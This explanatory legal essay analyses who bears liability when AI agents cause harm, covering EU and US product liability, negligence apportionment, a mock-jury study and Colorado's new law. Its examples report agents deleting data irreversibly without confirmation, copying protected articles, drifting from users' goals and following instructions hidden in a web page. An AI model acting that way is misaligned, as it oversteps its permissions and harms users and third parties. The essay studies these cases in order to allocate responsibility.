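- A *design defect* exists, under the most common test, when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and its absence makes the product not reasonably safe. Some courts instead consider whether the product is as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect.
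- A *warning defect* exists when reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk and their absence makes the product not reasonably safe.

When a model takes an unwanted step, the question is usually whether its design was defective, so the claimant has to identify a better design that the developer could reasonably have built. This is close to proving negligence. Herbosch would make the law stricter by treating poor training data as a manufacturing defect. That is sensible if someone accidentally trained the model on corrupted files, since the model then differs from the one its developer meant to build. It is less convincing if the model learned unwanted behavior from data the developer intended to use.

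American product liability also does not cover purely economic loss, meaning lost money that does not result from personal injury or property damage. American courts sometimes apply the same limit to negligence claims. Many mistakes by AI agents cause only this kind of loss.

### The European Union's new directive

The European Union's *Liability for defective products* (2024), or Directive 2024/2853, replaces a 1985 law that left it unclear whether software was a product. Under the new directive, AI systems are products whether customers install them or use them over the internet. Information is not a product, so the directive does not cover the contents of an e-book. It also excludes free open-source software that is not supplied commercially, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for the software's defects.

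The developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer, as does a company that sells it under its own brand, but an ordinary user does not. A deployer that offers an agent as its own product would therefore usually be a manufacturer. If the underlying model is a defective component, the victim can sue both the deployer and the model's developer for the full loss, and neither can exclude this liability by contract.

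A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after release. The directive's preamble, which guides courts but is not a rule, adds that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. This almost directly answers the argument from autonomy. Manufacturers also remain liable for defects that appear after release through updates or machine learning under their control. Warnings alone do not make a defective product safe. A third party's contribution to the harm, such as exploiting a security flaw, does not reduce the manufacturer's liability.

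A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available, although member states may restrict this defence. This would be hard to prove when the defect is a model's tendency to exceed its instructions, because that tendency is known and developers measure it.

The victim must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive offers more help than ordinary negligence law:

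- A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, in a form that people can understand. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court makes the same presumption if the product obviously malfunctioned or broke mandatory safety rules, including rules that require it to keep logs.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim need only show that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause of the damage.

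In the last case, a victim of an AI system does not have to explain how the system works. The manufacturer can contest every presumption.

These advantages apply to a narrow range of losses. Only individuals, not companies, can claim, and they can recover for death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and the loss of data that they do not use for work. Purely economic loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not qualify by themselves. Jason Lemkin would have had no claim for the records that Replit's agent deleted, because they were business data and he recovered them. The victims of Alice's agent would also have had no claim, because the agent exposed their documents but did not destroy them.

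ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point about agents that handle money. A company that sells such an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan makes clients bear the losses its agent causes.

### When the directive applies, and where

The directive came into force in December 2024, but it requires member states to change their own laws, with a deadline of 9 December 2026 according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The original text covered products placed on the market "after 9 December 2026", and the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* gives the same date. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed this to after 8 December, so the new rules also cover products placed on the market on 9 December.

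Older products remain under the 1985 law, but a software update or continued learning can change a product so substantially that it counts as new. The new rules might therefore apply to an agent released in the summer of 2026 if its provider later lets it make payments and this creates a new hazard that the provider did not foresee in its original risk assessment.

At least one country, Austria, is running late. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reported on 4 December that Austria had consulted on a draft law until 12 November but that the government had not yet put a bill before parliament. The delay matters because a directive does not normally create obligations between private parties until a state has put it into national law. Until then, an Austrian court could interpret the old law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allowed, but could not apply the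 directive itself against a software company.

The Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have eased the burden of proof in fault-based claims about AI, but later withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such rules after recent incidents involving AI agents, including some during testing before commercial release. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October that members of the European Parliament were divided over reviving the rules. A Green member compared AI to an exploding phone charger, which nobody would call innovative. The comparison suits physical injuries, which the product directive already covers. The case for a second directive is stronger for economic losses and discrimination claims, which the product directive leaves out.

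### The newsletter example under the three regimes

In variant 2, the agent copied an article that the writer had asked it to summarize. In variant 3, it followed the deployer's standing instruction to reproduce sources at length. The table separates who would be responsible under each regime from whether the newspaper could recover its loss, since the two are easy to confuse.

| Regime | Variant 2 | Variant 3 | The newspaper's loss |
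|---|---|---|---|
| Agency rules, by analogy | Deployer, or the writer if the writer had enough control | Deployer | Recoverable if the court applies the analogy within copyright law |
| Negligence | Deployer or developer, if a reasonable precaution was missing | Deployer | Probably not recoverable |
| EU product liability | Deployer, and the developer if the model was defective | Deployer | Not recoverable |

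Agency law gives the clearest answer in variant 2. The agent was doing its assigned job in a way the writer had not allowed, much like the bus driver in *Limpus*. A human employee who copied an article this way would make the employer liable for infringement. The deployer is the more plausible employer here, because the writer had no say in how the agent worked. In variant 3 the deployer ordered the conduct, and a principal is responsible for an act it tells an agent to do, so a court would not need to rely on vicarious liability.

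In a negligence claim, the newspaper could make a good case that somebody was careless, because inexpensive checks or tests would probably have revealed the copying in both variants. But because the newspaper lost only money, it may be unable to show that either company owed it a duty. The Copyright Act also displaces state-law claims that duplicate copyright claims. In *AF Holdings v. Doe* (2012), this was one reason a federal judge in California rejected a claim that a man had negligently left his internet connection open to someone who pirated a film. A negligence claim over the copied article would probably meet the same objection.

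The writer might have a better claim. If the newspaper wins damages from the writer, the writer could try to recover them from the deployer by arguing that the agent did not do what the deployer promised. The writer would most naturally sue in contract, which covers lost money, though the deployer's terms may limit the claim. The claim would be strongest in variant 3 if the deployer had advertised original writing while secretly instructing the agent to reproduce its sources.

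European product liability would not help the newspaper or the writer, because the newspaper is a company and both have lost only money. If the agent had also wiped the writer's family photographs while tidying up its files, and no backup existed, the writer could claim for the photographs. The writer still could not claim for the newsletter's subscriber list, because the writer used it for work.

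## Dividing fault by percentage among user, deployer and developer

Negligence law can divide fault among several parties, so it avoids the search for a single maker that critics dislike in the volitional conduct doctrine. When several parties are at fault for the same harm, American jurors usually assign each a percentage, which the judge uses to work out how much each party pays. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, jurors should consider what each party did, including how aware it was of the risk, and how closely its conduct was connected to the harm. Rerunning the agent's task can help jurors judge that connection, but not how careless each party was. A further difficulty with AI agents is that jurors may want to assign a percentage to the model, which cannot pay.

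### From percentages to money

A victim who was also careless may lose some or all of their compensation. Under comparative negligence, the award falls by the victim's share of the fault, so a victim who is 10% at fault for a $100,000 loss can recover $90,000. Under contributory negligence, which Maryland still applies, a victim with any fault at all recovers nothing. Many states combine these rules, reducing the award in proportion to the victim's fault but denying it entirely once that share reaches 50% (or 51% in some states).

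When more than one defendant is at fault, several liability means each pays only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole award from any of them, even one with 1% of the fault. That defendant can usually recover the others' shares from them afterwards, but it bears the risk that they can't pay. Some states impose joint and several liability only on a defendant with most of the fault, often at least 51%.

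Percentages matter less in copyright, because the Copyright Act makes joint infringers jointly and severally liable for statutory damages. In the newsletter example, the newspaper could collect those damages in full from any party the court counted as a maker of the copy.

### An agent that destroys $100,000 of data

Suppose an agent destroys a business's data, causing a $100,000 loss that the law allows the business to recover. The deployer also trained the model, so there is no separate developer. The jurors first assign 50% of the fault to the deployer, 20% to the user and 30% to the AI. The judge then explains that an AI system is not a legal person, so the jurors must reassign its 30 percentage points.

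They could give all 30 points to the deployer, much as courts add an employee's fault to the employer's. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), who studied how mock jurors handle this problem, cite a Pennsylvania case, *Spencer v. Johnson* (2021). The jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer. The court treated the employer as 64% at fault, which put the employer above the state's 60% threshold for joint and several liability.

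The jurors could instead divide the AI's 30 points between the deployer and the user in proportion to their own shares, as if the AI had never been involved. The deployer had 50 of the remaining 70 points, or 71.4%, and the user had 20, or 28.6%. When a defendant cannot pay, American courts commonly divide that defendant's share this way. In a 1983 California case, two defendants with shares of 10% and 40% ended up with 20% and 80%.

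The jurors could instead add 10 points each to the deployer, the user and the victim, even though they first found the victim blameless. Courts rarely divide a missing share equally, but jurors might if they only want the total to reach 100% again. The table assumes comparative negligence and several liability.

| Where the AI's 30 points go | Deployer owes | User owes | Victim bears |
|---|---|---|---|
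| All to the deployer | $80,000 | $20,000 | $0 |
| To the deployer and user in proportion | $71,429 | $28,571 | $0 |
| 10 points each to deployer, user and victim | $60,000 | $30,000 | $10,000 |

The last split, 60/30/10, produces very different results under the other rules.

| Rule on the victim's fault | Rule between defendants | Most the deployer can owe | Most the user can owe | Victim receives if both can pay | Victim receives if the user has no money |
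|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative | Several | $60,000 | $30,000 | $90,000 | $60,000 |
| Comparative | Joint and several | $90,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Contributory | Either | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Under contributory negligence, the victim would recover nothing because the jurors moved 10 points to the victim. Under a 50% bar, those points would reduce the award by only $10,000. With a 51% threshold for joint and several liability, the deployer, at 60%, would be liable for the full $90,000, while the user would owe no more than $30,000. Had the jurors moved all of the AI's points to the user, the deployer would have stayed at 50%, just below that threshold, and the victim would have received only $50,000 if the user had no money.

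### What mock jurors did with the AI's share

Nguyen and colleagues recruited 199 Americans online and gave each of them two of four invented cases, all involving a $100,000 loss:

- A fan cloned an influencer's voice, partly with an AI tool, and a scammer used one of the recordings to convince her husband that she had been kidnapped.
- A man with a kidney condition followed an AI diet plan and a friend's advice to fast, and ended up in hospital.
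- An editor uploaded a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system, which trained on it and later reproduced long excerpts for strangers.
- A restaurant owner asked an agent to fix his slow website. It found the server full and deleted older order data, most of which belonged to a neighbour's electronics shop on the same server.

In the first of the experiment's three phases, participants divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. They then learned that the AI system could not bear fault, and divided the fault again among the other three. Finally, they learned rules of apportionment and repeated the task while a calculator showed what each party would pay.

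Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks in both of their cases, 69 (36%) assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. Participants assigned it some fault in nearly 40% of judgments about the novel and 37% of those about the deleted data, but in only 16% about the kidnapping and 10% about the diet, where the deployer's system had not clearly caused the harm. One participant gave the AI 65% of the fault for the deletion because it had not checked with anyone first. Another gave it 35% but pointed out that the AI could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed it.

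Three participants illustrate how the division of fault could change in the second phase. All three first assigned 10% to the victim of the novel leak, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. In the second phase, one moved the AI's 15 points to the deployer. Another scaled up the other shares in proportion, to about 12% for the victim, 47% for the deployer and 41% for the user. The third assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the deployer and 45% to the user, which lowered the deployer's share and raised the other two.

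Nguyen and colleagues use "blame leakage" to mean the movement of the AI's blame to the victim or user. Leakage occurred in 71 of 97 judgments (73%) when measured against a baseline in which the deployer absorbs all of that blame. It occurred in 26 of 95 (27%) when measured against a baseline in which the remaining parties' shares increase proportionally. The lower figure is better evidence that people shifted blame, because the higher one also counts participants who kept the parties' relative shares the same. The higher figure still matters to anyone who thinks a company should answer for its system as it would for an employee. Both figures may include participants who changed their answers for reasons unrelated to the AI, because the study had no comparison group that reconsidered its answers with the AI still available to blame.

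### The moral crumple zone

In 2019 the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a similar pattern, in which the human nearest an automated system takes too much blame for its failure. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, a human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the system and the company that built it.

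The user of an agent is an obvious candidate for this role. The jury experiment only partly supports the comparison because, measured against proportional scaling, victims gained blame in 13 judgments, almost as many as the 16 in which users did. Earlier driving experiments, which Nguyen and colleagues summarize, had mixed results. In one, people blamed an automated driver less than a human driver when both made mistakes, while in another they blamed automated drivers more. The evidence better supports the concern that some blame moves away from the company than the concern that it always moves to the nearest human.

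### Whether jurors adjust the facts to suit the rule

A juror who knows that a victim with 50% of the fault will get nothing might be tempted to write 49%. One participant did this and called it a "small adjustment". Another, on learning about the 51% threshold, raised the deployer's share from 10% to exactly 51%. That participant assumed the deployer had led the user to believe the novel would be safe, which the case did not say.

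Such changes were rare. Among participants who learned a rule with a threshold, 10 of 258 judgments (3.9%) crossed it, compared with 3 of 131 (2.3%) in the group that learned only comparative negligence and several liability. None of the four threshold rules had a statistically significant effect by itself. Together, they increased findings on the victim's side of the threshold by an estimated 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6). None of the people who crossed a threshold and explained their new percentages cited the rule as a reason.

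These results are less reassuring about contributory negligence than about the other rules, because the victim started with between 1% and 20% of the fault in only 23% of the judgments meant to test that rule. The researchers expected jurors to be most tempted to reduce the victim's share to zero when it fell in that range.

The participants also differed from a real jury. All of them had at least a bachelor's degree and experience of online studies, and they individually judged one-paragraph cases. Real jurors hear witnesses and lawyers and then argue with one another, which might reduce blame leakage or spread it. The experiment is good evidence that blame leakage can happen, but its percentages don't predict how often it will happen in court.

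### Joint and several liability for careless deployers and users

Nguyen and colleagues propose that when two or more parties carelessly deploy or use generative AI and together cause a single harm, they should be jointly and severally liable. Nevada and Oregon generally use several liability in negligence cases but make exceptions for some environmental harms, such as spills of hazardous substances. The researchers would create a similar exception for AI.

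In the 60/30/10 example, the proposal would increase the victim's recovery from $60,000 to $90,000 if the user had no money. It would not restore the $10,000 the victim lost because jurors moved blame to the victim. The researchers acknowledge this limit, which applies to the 23 judgments in which blame moved only to the victim. They also accept that small developers and deployers would face higher costs, but think the stronger incentive to prevent harm justifies those costs.

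A more serious weakness is that the proposal covers users as well as deployers. If the deployer were a start-up that had run out of money, a user with savings and 30% of the fault might have to pay the whole $90,000. Nguyen and colleagues argue mainly that users usually have less money than deployers, which is a reason to make careless deployers cover users' shares but not to make users cover deployers' shares. An exception limited to deployers would fit that argument better.

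The researchers think jurors would be unlikely to invent fault to make a rich company pay. The experiment offers some support, since learning about joint and several liability changed findings by only an estimated 0.6 points. But the confidence interval runs from a fall of 6.4 points to a rise of 7.5, so a modest effect is still possible.

### Colorado's rule for developers and deployers

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* became law in May 2026 and applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. If someone sues for discrimination under state law over an automated system's role in a decision, the court must allocate fault among developers and deployers according to their relative fault. According to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, the act does not create a new right for individuals to sue, so a claimant must rely on existing discrimination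 law.

The rule applies only if the system materially influenced a "consequential decision", such as one about a person's job, education, home, loan, insurance, health care or public benefits. It would not cover a claim about deleted data or a copied article. The statute has no separate category for users. A shop owner who uses software to rank job applicants would probably count as a deployer.

A developer is liable under this rule only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed, configured or agreed to. If an employer used a tool designed for scheduling shifts to reject applicants, the employer would probably bear the fault alone. This protects developers from uses they did not plan for, but a developer that advertises an agent for "any office task" would find it harder to argue that screening applicants was not an intended use.

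The act creates no new joint and several liability but preserves any that existing law permits, so it does not settle whether a claimant can collect full damages from one company. It also does not assign the claimant a share of the fault where existing law would not. A defendant therefore could not use the new rule to shift blame to a rejected applicant, but jurors could still blame a victim in an ordinary negligence case.

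### How contracts move the cost

A jury's percentages determine what each party owes the victim, but a contract can change who finally bears the cost. It usually does this through an indemnity, a promise to reimburse someone for a liability. Suppose the deployer pays $80,000 for the destroyed data and the user pays $20,000. If the user had agreed to indemnify the deployer for claims arising from the user's tasks, the deployer could seek its $80,000 from the user, who would bear the entire loss. If the deployer had instead agreed to indemnify the user, the deployer would bear the full $100,000.

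Contracts between companies work in the same way. If a separate developer had trained the model and promised to cover half of the deployer's liability, each company would bear $40,000. If the contract capped the developer's responsibility at $5,000, the deployer would bear $75,000. These contracts do not reduce what the victim can claim, because the victim did not sign them. An indemnity also protects a company only to the extent that the party that gave it can pay.

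Nguyen and colleagues treat the developer and deployer as one company in all four cases, reasoning that two businesses can agree in advance how to share the cost. This assumption is realistic for two large companies but less so for a small business that has to accept a developer's standard terms. Because the cases combine the developer and deployer, the experiment also provides no evidence on how jurors would divide fault between them.

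The Colorado General Assembly made indemnities between developers and deployers void if they cover a company's liability for its own discriminatory conduct. The ban does not protect a deployer that used the system for an unintended purpose if the developer supplied the required documentation. Companies can still buy insurance against this liability.

### Yao's four questions about the harmful step

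None of these rules specifies how jurors should choose the percentages. Yao proposes starting with the agent's log and finding where the agent departed from what the user had authorized. The method draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people act together, by fitting their plans around one another's and adjusting as they go. Yao does not think current AI systems share plans with people, but argues that users often rely on them as if they did.

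Yao distinguishes three kinds of interaction. In pure tool use, a person controls each step. In collaborative planning, the agent works out how to achieve a person's goal, or the person acts on the agent's recommendations. In autonomous drift, the agent pursues an aim that the user never adopted. A single task can involve more than one kind, so a court would classify only the step that caused the harm, using four questions:

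1. Did a person set an overall objective?
2. Does a chain of stated subgoals or tool calls connect that objective to the harmful step?
3. Was the step within the agent's declared capabilities and permissions?
4. Did the agent take a high-risk step, such as an irreversible one or one affecting other people, without confirmation?

If the objective leads to the harmful step in an ordinary way, the step is part of the collaboration, even if the user did not authorize it. Yao then treats a user who set only the goal like the client of an independent contractor, and would hold the developer or deployer mainly responsible for the method. If the objective does not lead to the step in this way, the step is drift. Yao compares drift to a "frolic", the legal term for an employee's personal errand, and would free the user from liability and hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design.

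In the Davos case, the sponsorship was a means to the goal Heyneman had set. Yao would look mainly at whether the product had spending limits or asked for confirmation, but might assign Heyneman a share of the fault if he had knowingly given the agent general authority to make payments. For the agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer, the operator's share would depend on how much autonomy they had knowingly granted it and whether there had been warning signs.

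Yao also discusses a companion chatbot that drifts into encouraging self-harm, and would assign the user no responsibility. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Yao would place most of the fault on the lawyers if they had ignored a clear warning to check citations, but would shift more of it to the developer if the product had presented invented cases as real.

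In the restaurant owner's case, the method places most of the responsibility on the provider. The owner set an objective and gave the agent the server password. The chain from a slow website to a full server to deleted files is easy to follow, and the agent deleted the files irreversibly without asking, so the deletion counts as collaboration. This result is sensible, but a jury could not use it to decide whether the provider's share should be 50% or 80%. The method's questions also leave out the neighbour, who managed the server and had ignored two emails recommending backups. Participants in the jury experiment gave him 41% of the fault on average once they could no longer assign any to the AI.

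Collaboration may be hard to distinguish from drift, because a model's stated subgoal can be plausible without being the real reason for its action. Tool calls are better evidence. Yao acknowledges that the company most likely to be sued usually controls the log, and would let courts draw conclusions against a company that kept poor records. Yao also accepts that nobody has tested the framework against the outcomes of real cases. Strict liability for drift would need a change in American law, or at least a generous reading of it, because drift does not by itself prove a defective design.

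### A graph of each party's influence

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, concentrate on evidence about the system's design. In earlier work they argued that human and machine contributions are often impossible to separate. Here they try to compare the fault of the people behind the machine, using three kinds of evidence about the AI:

- The goals built into the system, such as what its training rewarded, are evidence of what its makers intended.
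- Its predictions and logged warnings are evidence of what they could have foreseen.
- Its safeguards are evidence of how much care they took.

A court would then draw a graph with a node for each person, company and AI agent. Arrows between the nodes show who influenced whom, and each arrow has a label and a weight of heavy, moderate or light. AI agents bear no liability and are included to connect the harm to the people who designed and used them.

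In the main example, a user asks an agent called CreatorBot for a report on market trends, and it creates other agents, called ScraperBots, which copy large amounts of protected material. The developer's arrow would be heavy if the developer had rewarded CreatorBot mainly for gathering data quickly, CreatorBot's logs had contained warnings of probable infringement, and its only safeguard had been a list of known pirate sites. In that case, the arrow from a user who had only asked for the report would be light. If the user had told CreatorBot to bypass a competitor's access restrictions, the user's arrow would be heavy too.

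Mukherjee and Chang add that if the product never tells users it has created other agents, the users' failure to stop those agents results from the design. They cite Elish on how opaque systems direct blame towards human operators. Their method could help with that problem because it makes jurors look at the developer's choices before judging the user's.

The weights are harder to turn into percentages. Suppose a court gave the provider of the restaurant owner's agent a heavy arrow because a confirmation step would have been easy to build, the neighbour a moderate arrow for ignoring the advice about backups, and the restaurant owner a light one. Mukherjee and Chang would let a court express the weights in words or numbers, but they give no formula for converting them into shares. If heavy, moderate and light count as 3, 2 and 1, the provider has 50% of the fault, the neighbour 33% and the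 restaurant owner 17%. If they count as 5, 3 and 1, the provider has 56%, the neighbour still 33% and the restaurant owner 11%.

In a state with a 51% threshold, that arbitrary choice of scale would determine whether the provider was jointly and severally liable. If the restaurant owner had no money, the neighbour would recover $50,000 on the first scale and about $66,700 on the second. The graph is therefore more useful for organizing evidence than for calculating shares.

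Mukherjee and Chang's account of foreseeability also needs limits. A developer that ignores its own system's warnings should answer for ignoring them, but they also suggest that developers should be responsible for knowing about risks described in the training data. A large language model's training data describes almost every danger people have written about, so nearly any harm could count as foreseeable. Yet their method assigns no fault for behaviour that a careful developer could not have predicted, which leaves the victim uncompensated. They also leave factual causation and the amount of damages to ordinary law.

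The graph accounts for outsiders better than Yao's questions do. Suppose the agent had deleted the data because it followed instructions hidden in a web page. Yao's method might classify the deletion as drift and assign the whole claim to the developer, but a graph can include the page's author. If the jury gave the author 60% of the fault, the deployer 30% and the user 10%, and nobody could find the author, the victim would recover at most $40,000 under several liability but could collect the full $100,000 from the deployer under joint and several liability.
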